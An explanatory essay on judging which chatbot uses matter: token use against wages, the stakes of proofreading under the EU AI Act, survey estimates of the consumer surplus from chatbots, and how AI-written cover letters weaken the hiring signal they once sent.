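In June 2026, Anthropic reported that conversations about better-paid work tend to use more computing. It counted the tokens in each work conversation, including the text Claude read, the text it wrote and its internal reasoning. A typical conversation matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as one matched to the worst-paid third. For example, conversations about the tasks of marketing managers, who earn $80 an hour, used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about the tasks of editors, who earn $37.

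The link is noisy, though. Pharmacists earn $68 an hour and statistical assistants $24, yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used only about a twentieth as many tokens. A plausible explanation is that a question about a medicine and its answer can both be short, while statistical work often means feeding in large tables. If so, the carer's question would use very few tokens and the charity worker's spreadsheet quite a lot, whatever the stakes.

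About 44% of the link between wages and tokens comes from the kind of output people ask for. Conversations about building an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. One app-building conversation therefore uses as many tokens as 15 or more explanations.

These figures give a reasonable first idea of which uses take up computing capacity, although Anthropic did not adjust them for which model answered, and some models need more computing per token than others. They are a poor guide to which uses deserve that capacity.

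### What happens if the answer is wrong

The European Union's AI Act puts special duties on companies whose AI systems are for "high-risk" uses, meaning those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Recital 53*, an explanatory passage in the Act, describes systems that are used in a high-risk area but don't pose a significant risk, because they don't affect the substance of any decision. One example is software that improves the language of "previously drafted documents". The reasoning is that a person has already done the main work and the software only improves on it.

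Proofreading is a good test of this idea. Suppose three people who are still learning English each ask a chatbot to correct the grammar in a short text. One is writing a birthday note, one a statement for an asylum claim and one a safety notice for a cleaning company. All three make the same mistake with "since".

| Text | Draft | What the writer means | Fluent but wrong correction |
|---|---|---|---|
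| Birthday note | We are friends since ten years. | We have been friends for ten years. | We were friends for ten years. |
| Asylum statement | I was in prison since three weeks when my brother died. | I had been in prison for three weeks when my brother died. | I was in prison for three weeks, when my brother died. |
| Safety notice | The room is closed since one hour after spraying. | The room stays closed for one hour after spraying. | The room has been closed for one hour since spraying. |

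The three requests are almost identical in content, effort and the computation they require. In a usage log, all three would count as writing, though the safety notice might be classed as work and the other two as personal. A wrong correction has very different consequences in each case. The friend laughs, but the official handling the asylum claim notices that the statement doesn't match the four months in prison the applicant described at the interview, and starts to doubt the whole account. A cleaner reads the notice, thinks the hour is over and walks into a room full of insecticide.

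A current chatbot would usually get all three right, but rare errors add up. Suppose one correction in 1,000 changes the meaning, and one in 20 of those gets past the writer and affects what happens next. A million corrected birthday notes would then confuse 50 friends, while a million corrected asylum statements would damage 50 people's claims. The benefits also grow with the stakes. Clear English might make an applicant's story believable, so high stakes are a reason for care but not necessarily for avoiding the chatbot.

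The recital's reasoning applies well to the birthday note and most business letters, but less well to the asylum statement, whose exact wording is part of the evidence. The Act still wouldn't treat the applicant's request as high-risk, because its asylum entry covers systems that authorities use to examine claims, not help for the people making them.

Stakes come closer to what people mean by "consequential" than wages, time or topic do. They are also the hardest to measure, because they depend on who will read the text, what they will do with it and whether anybody checks it first. Often none of that appears in the conversation.

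### The user's own judgement

Users usually know what their requests are for, which gives them an advantage over any program that reads the logs in judging which ones matter. An asylum applicant, for example, knows that her statement matters more than a birthday note.

Users' choice of model can indicate which tasks they consider important. Claude's paying users can switch to Opus, a stronger model that uses up their allowance faster. Anthropic found that people used Opus for 34% of software developers' tasks but 12% of tutors' tasks. Across all occupations, the share using Opus rose by only 1.5 percentage points for each extra $10 an hour in the wage for a task. At that rate, the $44 gap between statistical assistants and pharmacists would correspond to less than seven points. People may also stay with the weaker model because it handles the task well or because they are short of money,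 so their choice is an imperfect measure of a task's importance.

Users can also be wrong about the stakes, or learn of them only later. In Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, an American freelancer credits Claude with putting together the "historical pieces" that led to a proper diagnosis after more than nine years of misdiagnosis. Anthropic chose this quotation to show AI helping people, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does describe a personal conversation that mattered enormously to the user. Someone given a false diagnosis by a chatbot might be just as grateful, at least for a while, which is why trials of health advice measure people's outcomes as well as their opinions of the answers.

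### Is the distinction worth keeping?

The best argument for keeping the distinction between trivial and consequential uses is that governments and companies have to set priorities. A regulator cannot test every kind of request, and it would be odd to spend as much effort on requests for birthday notes as on questions about medicines. Electricity and chips also have other uses, and Nadella's reason for his test at Davos was that energy is scarce.

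The main argument against separating the two is that nobody can supply a general tool for its serious uses alone. The same model on the same chips corrects a birthday note and an asylum statement. To serve only the asylum applicant, the company would have to find out why each person was asking, and that would require much more prying into private conversations. People would also soon learn to call everything urgent. Charging for heavy use would save computing capacity without asking about motives, but it would favour a marketing manager over an asylum applicant.

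European regulators have run into the same difficulty. Under the AI Act, a system's classification depends largely on its *intended purpose*, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, advertising and other documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, because those uses would then count as part of its intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the company's marketing promotes them.

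The guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the duties themselves, until December 2027 for the Act's list of high-risk uses. But the approach avoids having to sort millions of individual requests. Its weakness is that people will still ask an all-purpose chatbot about things its maker has ruled out.

Trivial uses may also prepare people for serious ones. Someone who has asked for party food ideas and haikus, both typical requests from newer Claude users, may be better at phrasing a question about a tenancy dispute. Anthropic found that conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed for people who had signed up at least six months earlier, and about 3 points more likely when it compared people doing the same kind of task. This is weak evidence that people learn by practising, because Claude rated the success,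 people who found it useless had probably stopped using it, and many early users had technical skills.

The distinction between trivial and consequential uses is real, but it works better for kinds of use than for single requests. Stakes are the right basis for deciding where to test chatbots hardest and where to require a human check, for example when a hospital or an immigration office adopts one. Wages and working time help estimate how AI might affect paid work, and token counts help plan computing capacity. None of these is a good reason to dismiss the carer's question. The user's own judgement is the best starting point for assessing private value, provided that someone also checks what happened afterwards.

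Chatbot makers can also reduce the need to know the stakes by having the chatbot point out any correction that might change the meaning, instead of making it silently. This would take the writer of the birthday note a few extra seconds, but it would give the asylum applicant a chance to catch the error.

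## How much are chatbots worth to their users?

Economists have tried to estimate the value of chatbots by asking users how much they would need to be paid to go without them. The main American estimate is about $172 billion a year. This method measures the value of a free service better than GDP does, but nobody in the survey actually had to give up chatbots. Much of the total also comes from a minority of users who refused even the largest offer.

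### Why GDP misses the value of a free service

GDP counts goods and services at their prices, so it leaves out the help people get from a free chatbot, and it can even fall when they benefit. If a job applicant has a free chatbot correct her cover letter instead of paying an editor $50, and the corrections are equally good, the $50 of editing disappears from GDP even though she has just as good a letter and $50 to spend on something else.

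*Consumer surplus* is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. New England Public Media's *What do you actually get when you pay for AI?* (2026) describes Kirby Plessas, a technology enthusiast who pays $40 a month for ChatGPT and Gemini and uses them to plan family parties and adjust cocktail recipes. If the two together were worth $100 a month to her (an invented figure), her surplus would be $60, which GDP would not include because it measures only the $40 she pays.

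For something people already have, economists usually measure surplus by *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment a person would take to give it up for a stated time. If Plessas gave up her chatbots, she would also save the $40, so she should accept any offer above $60. Her willingness to accept therefore equals her surplus.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and their co-authors want statisticians to publish a measure called GDP-B (B for benefits), which would count the surplus from free and new goods. Collis estimates in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that including Facebook alone would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth from 2004 to 2017.

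### One offer per person

For their March 2026 survey, Brynjolfsson and colleagues recruited 2,000 American users of generative AI through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept 1,908 responses. They offered each person one randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500 to give up tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot for one month, starting the next morning. The person could only say yes or no.

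A single answer says little about a person's valuation, since someone who refuses $20 might want $21 or $2,000. But the offers are assigned at random, so the seven groups should be alike, and the share accepting at each price shows how valuations are spread across users. The shares below are derived from figures Collis gives for an earlier survey with slightly different offers.

| Offer for one month | Users who would give up AI tools |
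|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

The shares rise unevenly. They barely move between $55 and $150, for example, which is probably noise. The researchers therefore fit a smooth curve, called a logit, to the answers:

**share accepting an offer of p dollars = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))**

Here α reflects how willing people are to give up chatbots in general, and β reflects how quickly that willingness grows as the offer rises. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the offer, raising it from $10 to $20 changes the odds of accepting as much as raising it from $100 to $200.

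The median, the price that half of users would accept, was $11.48 in March 2026. The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. Suppose one user would accept $10 or more and another would accept $30 or more. Both refuse offers below $10, and one of the two refuses offers between $10 and $30, so the area is 10 + (½ × 20) = $20, which is the average of $10 and $30. The researchers got a mean of $124.50, but they stopped at $500, their highest offer, so someone who would want $5,000 counts as wanting $500.

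### From one user to $172 billion

The national total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by twelve months:

**$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = about $172 billion a year**

The number of users comes from a separate survey, in which 56% of adults used generative AI, and a census count of people aged 18 to 64. This leaves out older users, so the total is too low.

The same calculation for 2025 gives $98 × 98.78 million × 12, or about $116 billion. Of the $56 billion increase, roughly $31 billion comes from existing users' higher average valuation, $19 billion from growth in the number of users and $5 billion from the interaction between the two. In an update for July 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the total at $183 billion. Value per user had fallen slightly since March, so all of the growth came from new users, and there must have been at least seven million of them. The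 average could have fallen simply because new users valued chatbots less than existing users did.

The April paper gives the 2025 median as $3.39 in a table and $2.27 in the text, and it puts growth in users at 21%, although its own table implies 17%. The text also refers to giving up "all AI tools", but the wording in the questionnaire is "any AI tool". Respondents who thought the offer covered only one chatbot, and planned to switch to another, would have accepted less money.

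A bigger problem is that the starting point for the growth figures is unclear. The paper dates the $98 average to July 2025, but Collis attributes it to a survey at the end of 2024. In a Wall Street Journal article excerpted by Marginal Revolution, he and Brynjolfsson reported a surplus of $97 billion "in 2024 alone", which is $98 multiplied by a smaller number of users. Collis also lists $400 as the earlier survey's highest offer, while the paper gives $500 for both surveys. If the researchers capped valuations at $400 when they calculated the earlier mean, raising the cap to $500 would by itself explain about $18 of the $26.50 increase. The median doesn't depend on the cap and also rose, so valuations probably did go up, but the reported 27% increase in the mean is uncertain.

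### How uneven the value is

The mean is almost eleven times the median, so a minority of users must value chatbots far more than the rest. In March 2026, 12% of those offered $500 refused it. Counting each of them at $500, they account for 0.12 × $500 = $60 of the $124.50 mean, or nearly half. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't publish this calculation, but it follows from their figures. With seven offers, about 270 people would have seen the $500 one, so the 12% is only around 33 people.

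The fitted curve gives these users even more weight. Its median of $11.48 and mean of $124.50 imply that about 17.5% of users would refuse $500, compared with the reported 12%. A curve with the same median that matched the 12% would give a mean of about $100 and a total of about $138 billion. That total is still large, but the headline estimate depends a lot on the shape of the curve at the top, where there are few answers.

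Half of users would accept less than the price of a cheap lunch to give up every chatbot for a month. If all users valued chatbots at the median, the total would be only $16 billion. Chatbots could therefore be marginal to the typical user even though they are valuable in total.

Frequency of use is the strongest predictor of a high valuation. Regular users' median valuation is $36.90 higher than infrequent users', after adjusting for other characteristics. Using AI at work adds $9.10. Almost half of the sample used it for work, so the estimate covers much more than personal uses such as recipes and birthday notes. The estimate also overlaps with GDP. If a freelancer refuses $500 to give up chatbots because she would lose $600 of paid work, GDP already includes that income, whatever happens to measured productivity.

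### Which uses go with a higher value

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked what people used AI for. The right-hand column below shows how much less likely users who mentioned each use were to accept a given offer than users who did not. A larger number means a higher valuation.

| Use | Share of respondents | Reduction in chance of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Seeking information | 84% | 7.4 points |
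| Technical help | 40% | 6.4 points |
| Practical guidance | 55% | 4.6 points |
| Self-expression (including chat and relationships) | 22% | 4.3 points |
| Writing | 54% | 2.9 points |
| Multimedia | 36% | 1.6 points |

The differences for writing and multimedia are small enough to be due to chance, and the evidence for self-expression is weaker than for the three uses above it. Writing help could still be valuable, since its margin of error runs from about −1 to 7 points, which includes the estimate for practical guidance. The comparison also holds frequency of use constant, so if writing help leads someone to use a chatbot every day, much of its value is counted under frequency.

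Help with writing might add less value partly because people have good alternatives, such as spell-checkers. But in an experiment with 379 American Prolific workers, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that participants were willing to give up some of their pay for AI help with essays and stories, especially when the AI wrote text for them and the task was creative. The help saved these workers effort on a paid task, which is a different benefit from improving a letter.

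People may understate the value of more personal uses. In *Demand for Conversational AI*, Ash, Capozza and Galletta (2026) asked 1,989 Americans about invented AI services that differed in purpose, price and other features. Practical assistance attracted the most interest and romance the least. Making a service free raised interest sharply, but less so for friendship and romance, which suggests that embarrassment also put people off. People also thought that others were more interested than they were themselves. After the researchers corrected for stigma, the estimated surplus from a free romantic companion turned positive. The correction assumes that the gap between people's own interest and the interest they attributed to others reflects hidden demand, but some people may simply be wrong about what others want.

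### Would people really refuse the money?

Nobody in the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues received the payment or lost access to a chatbot. People can answer hypothetical questions carelessly, and they lose nothing by refusing an imaginary $500. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that any bias probably affects every round of the survey, so changes over time are more informative than the values from any single round. That is reasonable if the surveys are otherwise the same, so the confusion over the earlier survey's date and offers matters more.

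The bias could also go the other way. Collis reports that for Facebook, valuations with real stakes were 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones. Perhaps people agree to give something up more easily when they know they won't have to. Facebook is much harder to replace than any one chatbot, though, because a user's friends are there. It would therefore be wrong to multiply the chatbot figure by 3.5.

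People say they would *pay* far less for chatbots than the mean amount they would want for giving them up. Recon Analytics (2026), a consultancy, surveyed almost 25,000 people who mainly use the free version of ChatGPT. Those who used it several times a day would pay $11.80 a month on average, and those who used it a few times a month would pay $4.92. The gap arises partly because people generally want more to give up a thing than they would spend to get it, and because income limits what they can pay. It also arises because the questions differed. A ChatGPT user who declines to pay can switch to a free rival, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about going without all chatbots.

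Only about 3% of American households were paying for AI in February 2026, according to New England Public Media, based on Bank of America's customer data. In the Prolific sample, 25.5% had a subscription. That figure is higher partly because the sample contains only AI users and partly because it includes subscriptions that employers pay for.

Even so, people who take online surveys for money may be unusually keen on AI. Claude's share of users was 19% in the sample, while Pew Research Center's figures for all adults imply a share of about 12% among chatbot users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they surveyed only AI users and took the number of users from elsewhere. An enthusiastic panel therefore wouldn't inflate the user count, but it could still inflate the average valuation. But heavy users don't seem to be badly over-represented, since 44% of the sample said they used AI regularly,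 and about half of chatbot users in Pew's survey used one daily.

### When a high price is a bad sign

Willingness to accept measures how much people would mind losing a chatbot today, which can differ from how much better off it has made them. Suppose an applicant could proofread her own letters fairly well before she had a chatbot, and would have wanted $10 a month to do without one. After two years of relying on it, she is out of practice and wants $30. The survey would record a gain of $20, though the only change is that her own proofreading has got worse.

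Some evidence suggests that this could happen. A newsletter, The Slow AI, describes a 2026 preprint reporting three randomised trials in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics and reading problems. After 10 to 15 minutes of AI help, people who lost access did worse than those who had never had it, and were more likely to give up. Worse performance in a single session does not show a lasting loss of skill, but this kind of effect would raise users' valuations of chatbots without raising their welfare.

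Fear of falling behind can also push valuations up. *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025) used real incentives to measure parents' demand for AI tools for their teenagers' education. Parents would pay more when more other teenagers used the tools, and these social forces raised willingness to pay by more than 60%. Each family's valuation is genuine, but some of it would disappear if all the families gave up the tools together, so adding up individual valuations overstates what the group would lose. The total also leaves out costs to non-users. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) found that counting these costs could turn social media's surplus from positive to negative.

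The one-month period probably has the opposite effect. The charity worker could put off comparing two years of donations until her month was up, but she couldn't put it off for a year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue for this reason that the loss from a year without AI might be more than twelve times the loss from a month without it. That seems likely for people who use chatbots for occasional large tasks. But someone who uses one every day might find the first month the hardest and then get used to the alternatives.

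### Have people given up chatbots for money?

The best test would be to pay people to stop using chatbots and check that they did. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of deactivation experiment to value Facebook for 53,083 of its users. Several of the researchers worked for Facebook's owner, Meta, which can tell whether an account is active. A chatbot version would be harder to enforce because participants could switch to a rival's chatbot or a second device, and no published study seems to have done this.

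The University of Calgary's *How AI Chatbots Affect Cognition, Behavior, and Physiology across Access/Abstinence Phases* takes volunteers through about two weeks of normal use, a block they can bypass, a full block and a return to normal use. It measures thinking, productivity and stress, so it could show what people lose without a chatbot, but not how much money would compensate them.

*Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) is a registered trial in France with a planned 10,000 participants. Half are randomly assigned to have daily personal conversations with a chatbot for 28 days, and then all participants state what payment they would want to forgo AI for a week. The payment question appears to be hypothetical, but random assignment makes it possible to test whether the conversations change people's answers. If a month of daily conversations raised the payment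 people wanted without making them happier or less lonely, that would suggest that part of the payment reflects habit. The registry lists no results yet.

Experiments with real money can more easily measure the value of gaining a chatbot. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four chatbots and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one of the four at random. Anyone who had bid at least the cost of providing it got access at that cost, and everyone else paid nothing and got no access. Since a bid couldn't change the price, participants did best by bidding exactly what the subscription was worth to them. But they could still use ordinary chatbots, so their bids measure the value of one more chatbot, which may be very little even if losing all chatbots would be a serious loss.

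### How the value compares with revenue

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion with about $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI, and conclude that users get most of the benefit. The revenue figure is an old forecast for 2025, published by the research firm Gartner in July of that year. Cassette Group's *The Price We Pay* reports that OpenAI alone was making about $2 billion a month by March 2026. That includes sales to businesses and customers abroad, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the true ratio is now unlikely to be as high as twelve to one. The surplus would still be several times what American consumers spend.

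Social value depends on the cost of providing the service, not on revenue. The same newsletter cites leaked documents in which OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026. If companies charge users less than it costs to serve them, investors are paying for part of the users' surplus, and some of that surplus would disappear if prices rose to cover costs.

### Does the time saved at home add up?

Another approach is to look at how people spend their time. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied browsing on the home computers of American households that let the company Comscore track them. They compared 2024 with 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and sorted websites into leisure (such as games and streaming) and productive (such as education, job search and shopping).

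The researchers used browsing data from 2021 to identify the households that spent the most time on things ChatGPT would later be able to do. Those households were more likely to start using ChatGPT, so the researchers could estimate its effect from differences that existed before its release. Comparing users with non-users directly would be misleading, because losing a job, for example, may lead someone both to start using ChatGPT and to spend more time on job sites. The researchers' method works only if 2021 browsing has no other link to later changes in how households spend their time.

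The researchers found that taking up ChatGPT raised leisure's share of browsing time by about 31 percentage points and cut the productive share by about 21. Total time on productive sites hardly changed, while leisure time rose to about 4.5 times its previous level. When households spend more time online, they normally spend more time on both chores and leisure. Given the rise in leisure, the researchers' model predicts that productive time should have nearly tripled. Because it didn't, they infer that ChatGPT let people finish their chores faster, with an efficiency gain of between 76% and 176%.

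The size of that gain isn't credible. The estimate for productive time is compatible with anything from a fall of almost two-thirds to a near tripling, so it doesn't show that productive time was unchanged. The published percentages are also scaled down. In the model, people who can do chores faster also do more of them, and the percentages count only the part of an efficiency gain that appears as saved time. Undoing that scaling with the researchers' preferred assumptions implies that tasks become more than 30 times as efficient. Even their own example of a dramatic saving, diagnosing a leaking tap in under two minutes instead of 20 to 30, is a gain of only 10 to 15 times. In Augmented Returns' *The largest productivity impact of AI may be happening at home*, one of the researchers accepts that the assumptions "can be debated".

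The direction of the effect is more believable. Around the time people visited ChatGPT, 80% of their browsing was productive, 25 percentage points more than for similar people who never used it. Households that started using it also spent a smaller share of their time on search engines. But many of the sites users visited alongside ChatGPT were for coursework, and finishing homework faster may not be a benefit if the student learns less. The data also stop in 2024 and leave out phones.

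At the average American wage of $37.30 an hour, the mean valuation of $124.50 a month equals the pay for about three hours and 20 minutes of work, and the median of $11.48 equals about 18 minutes. Most people value their free time at less than their wage, so a chatbot would have to save them somewhat more time than this to be worth those amounts. Those savings are still plausible, the larger for a regular user and the smaller for an occasional one.

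### What does a newer model add?

All of these figures compare having chatbots with not having them, so they don't measure the value of better models. Companies spend heavily on improving models, but a user who is happy with recipes from last year's model may get no extra benefit from this year's.

Caoui (2025), in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs*, comes closest to measuring the difference. He used about 85,000 votes from LMArena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. He estimated from these votes that the models available in July 2025 gave users 38% more surplus than those available a year earlier if people pick the best model for each request, and 54% more if they stick with a single company. About 60% of the gain came from more capable models and the rest from things like tone and formatting, which mattered more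 for practical guidance than for coding.

Caoui applies the percentages to the $98 survey average to get $37.40 to $52.90 a month. This is a big step, because a vote shows which of two answers somebody prefers when they see both, not how much they would mind getting only the worse one. In everyday use, people rarely see the better answer they missed. His model also leaves out the trouble of switching, and some users prefer what they already have. Caoui notes that after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o because users missed its style.

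The slight fall in value per user between March and July 2026 also doesn't show whether newer models are worth more to users than older ones, because the mix of users was changing. Researchers could test this by offering people money to go back to last year's model for a month. A widower who chats about the news might accept $1, even if he would refuse $500 to give up chatbots altogether.

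## Does help with proofreading and writing benefit anyone but the writer?

Writing help benefits other people when it makes a text easier to understand or use. It can harm them when they rely on the text to judge the writer, or when it gives them more to read. Writers themselves seem to get only modest value from it, since using chatbots for writing is only weakly linked to how much payment people want for giving up chatbots. Its value to everyone else depends partly on how much of the writing the chatbot does.

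### Correcting, rewording and composing

*Correcting* means fixing mistakes and leaving the rest alone. *Rewording* means putting the writer's points into new sentences. *Composing* means producing text from an instruction, often with points the writer hadn't thought of. If a job applicant types "I work in a bakery since 2021", a chatbot can correct it to "I have worked in a bakery since 2021", reword it as "I bring several years of bakery experience", or compose a whole letter from her CV and the job advertisement. These categories can overlap, because a bad correction can change the meaning, as in the asylum statement.

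YouGov's April 2026 survey shows roughly how people divide between the three. The right-hand column below is each share multiplied by the 41% of adults who write with AI.

| Use of AI in writing | People who write with AI | All adults (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording sentences or phrases | 45% | 18% |
| Writing parts of a text | 38% | 16% |
| Revising whole texts | 32% | 13% |
| Writing whole texts, then editing them | 22% | 9% |
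| Writing whole texts, sent unedited | 14% | 6% |

People could choose several answers, so the rows overlap. The survey had no option for correction alone, and someone who only has AI check their spelling might have chosen "revising" or "other". Other polls also don't separate correction from writing. Verasight's *AI Adoption in 2026* (2026) found that 45% of respondents use AI to "write or edit" personal messages, emails or social media posts, which could mean anything from fixing a comma to having a chatbot write a condolence note.

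Academic conferences have had to set more careful rules for using AI in papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to disclose substantive use of AI in their 2027 papers but exempts minor copy-editing and improvements to the grammar or clarity of their own text. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 but allowed disclosed help with grammar and fluency. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues explain in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* (2026) that authors may now use AI to create content as long as they disclose it and take full responsibility.

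### What correction did for jobseekers

The largest experiment on correcting people's writing took place in 2021, before ChatGPT. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) studied 480,948 people who were signing up to an online marketplace for freelance work. A random half of them got a writing tool that underlined mistakes in the profile that served as their CV and suggested fixes, which they could accept or reject. The main comparison covers the 194,700 people who wrote something in their profile and got the platform's approval.

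Within a month, employers had hired about 3.1% of the people without the tool and 3.3% of those with it. That is an 8% increase, with a margin of error from 3% to 13%. About one more person found work for every 400 who had the tool. Among people who found hourly work, those with the tool earned 8.4% more an hour, but this difference could be due to chance.

The text changed very little on average. The share of correctly spelled words rose by about 0.09 percentage points from 96.4%, or roughly one more correct word in every 16 CVs. Most of the improvement came from the worst spellers, and the tool also reduced other mistakes, such as confusing similar words.

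The researchers describe two explanations for why better writing helped. On the "clarity view", mistakes make it harder for an employer to see what an applicant can do, so correcting them helps both sides. On the "signaling view", mistakes reveal something about the applicant, such as carelessness, and correcting them hides it. If the signaling view were right, employers should have been disappointed with some of the people they hired. The researchers found no sign of this, as the average private rating was 8.84 out of ten in both groups.

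The ratings are weaker evidence for the clarity view than they seem. Only about 7% of the people hired in the group with the tool were extra hires. If those people had been rated a full point lower out of ten, the group's average would have fallen by 0.07, about the size of the estimate's standard error. The researchers calculate that a gap of 2.3 points would be surprising given their results, but they could easily have missed a smaller one.

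It is also unclear how much the jobseekers gained as a group. People with and without the tool competed for the same work, and the researchers couldn't measure how many of the extra hires took work from other jobseekers. They argue that some displacement would be welcome, because newcomers, who struggle to get a first job, might take work from established freelancers. But newcomers overall would not gain if those with the tool took work from those without it, and that part of the effect would disappear if everyone had the tool.

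The experiment probably overstates how much a chatbot helps applicants correct their writing today. It compared an automatic checker with no special help, but most applicants now have a free checker in their browser or word processor. For them, the advantage of a chatbot is that it can catch mistakes the checker misses, and can reword and compose text.

The best-known early test of composing with a chatbot is an experiment that Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang published in *Science* in 2023. They gave professionals short writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as press releases and delicate emails, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access worked faster and got higher marks from graders in their own occupations, and the weaker writers gained most. The models are far better now, so these speed and quality gains are mainly of historical interest. The experiment also had no real recipients,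 such as an employer who wants to know what a letter reveals about its sender as well as whether it is good.

### How good prose becomes a signal and stops being one

Economists call something a *signal* if it reveals a hidden quality because people without that quality would find it too difficult or expensive to imitate. The idea comes from a 1973 paper on job markets by the economist Michael Spence. It also applies to cover letters.

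Suppose a letter tailored to a particular bakery improves an applicant's chances by an amount she values at $30. An experienced baker can write one in half an hour, at a cost of $10 in time and effort. Someone unsuited to the job would need two hours to learn enough to sound convincing, at a cost of $40. So the baker writes a tailored letter and the other applicant sends a standard one, which lets the employer tell them apart even without being able to check anything in either letter.

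A chatbot then lets both of them send a tailored letter for a few cents. The letter no longer distinguishes the better applicant, so a sensible employer stops giving it weight. The baker has saved half an hour but lost her advantage. She can't recover it by writing her own letter, because the employer can't know that she did. Only 25% of Americans told YouGov that they could always or usually tell AI-written text from a person's.

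The signal depends on a tailored letter costing good and bad applicants different amounts. If it had always cost everyone $10, both applicants would have sent one and the employer would have learned little even before chatbots. Facts in a letter also keep their value if the employer can check them. A chatbot can write a good description of six years at a bakery, but the employer can still ask the bakery whether the applicant worked there.

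### Who gains and who loses when cover letters are free

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) tests this idea with data from Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and mid-2024. A language model scored a large sample of the proposals on nine criteria, five for how well the proposal fitted the job and four for general quality, such as correct English and a professional tone.

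Before ChatGPT, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. By spring 2024, the equivalent price cut had fallen to about $15. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those with higher scores tended to come from workers who had spent less time on the application.

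When Galdin and Silbert separated the two kinds of criteria, they found that employers had been paying for tailoring and that general quality made no clear difference. This suggests that correcting a letter does little to weaken its signal to employers, while having a chatbot compose a tailored one can destroy that signal. The result seems to conflict with the CV experiment, in which correction helped people get hired, but that experiment tested newcomers' profiles and randomly assigned the help, whereas Galdin and Silbert compared proposals whose writers differed in many other ways.

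They then simulated a market in which proposals take no effort to write and reveal nothing about ability, while everything else stays as it was before ChatGPT.

| Outcome | Change without the signal |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the most able fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth of workers | +14% |
| Average wages | −5% |
| Workers' total surplus | −4% |
| Employers' total surplus | less than +1% |
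| Combined surplus | −1% |

The most able workers lose because employers can no longer identify them, so they choose more on price. Able workers tend to charge more, partly because they have better alternatives. Among the most able, those with the highest costs do worst, with 24% fewer hires. Employers are about as well off as before, since they hire weaker workers but pay them less. Counting the time workers save on writing, the combined loss to workers and employers is small. Letters that take no effort to write mostly shift work to people whom employers would have rejected with better information.

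These are estimates from a model. Galdin and Silbert inferred ability from the effort that workers put into proposals before ChatGPT, and the simulation assumes that the signal disappears completely.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same platform's AI letter-writer in April 2023. Only workers on certain paid plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it. They followed more than five million applications for jobs in web programming and internet marketing over eight months. They measured tailoring by how closely the keywords in a letter matched those in the job post.

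The link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the launch, and it weakened most among employers with recent hiring experience. It also weakened for letters written without the tool, so workers who had changed nothing about how they applied got less credit for their effort. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs and reviews. The link between reputation and replies grew by 22%, which is bad for newcomers, who have no past jobs to show.

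However, Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, completed jobs or wages. That doesn't contradict the simulation, because the tool wrote about 17% of letters, the data cover only five months after its launch, and a 1% fall in the value of the whole market would be hard to detect. Both studies also concern short freelance jobs, which employers often fill based on a few lines of text. A hospital hiring a nurse can check qualifications and hold an interview, so an uninformative letter would do it less harm.

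Most workers sent the tool's drafts with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer editing a draft, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of roughly 0.44%. This comparison is between letters by the same worker, so the difference isn't simply due to better workers editing more. But workers may also spend longer on letters for jobs that suit them, which would produce the same pattern.

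### Writers working in a second language

The best argument for writing help is that it helps people whose English makes them seem less skilled than they are. A strong programmer in Lahore may need an hour to write what a weaker one in Leeds writes in ten minutes. That extra time has little to do with programming skill, so a tool that removes it should make the employer's choice fairer. Cui and colleagues, who measured tailoring and not fluency, found that workers who had previously written the least tailored letters improved most with the AI tool.

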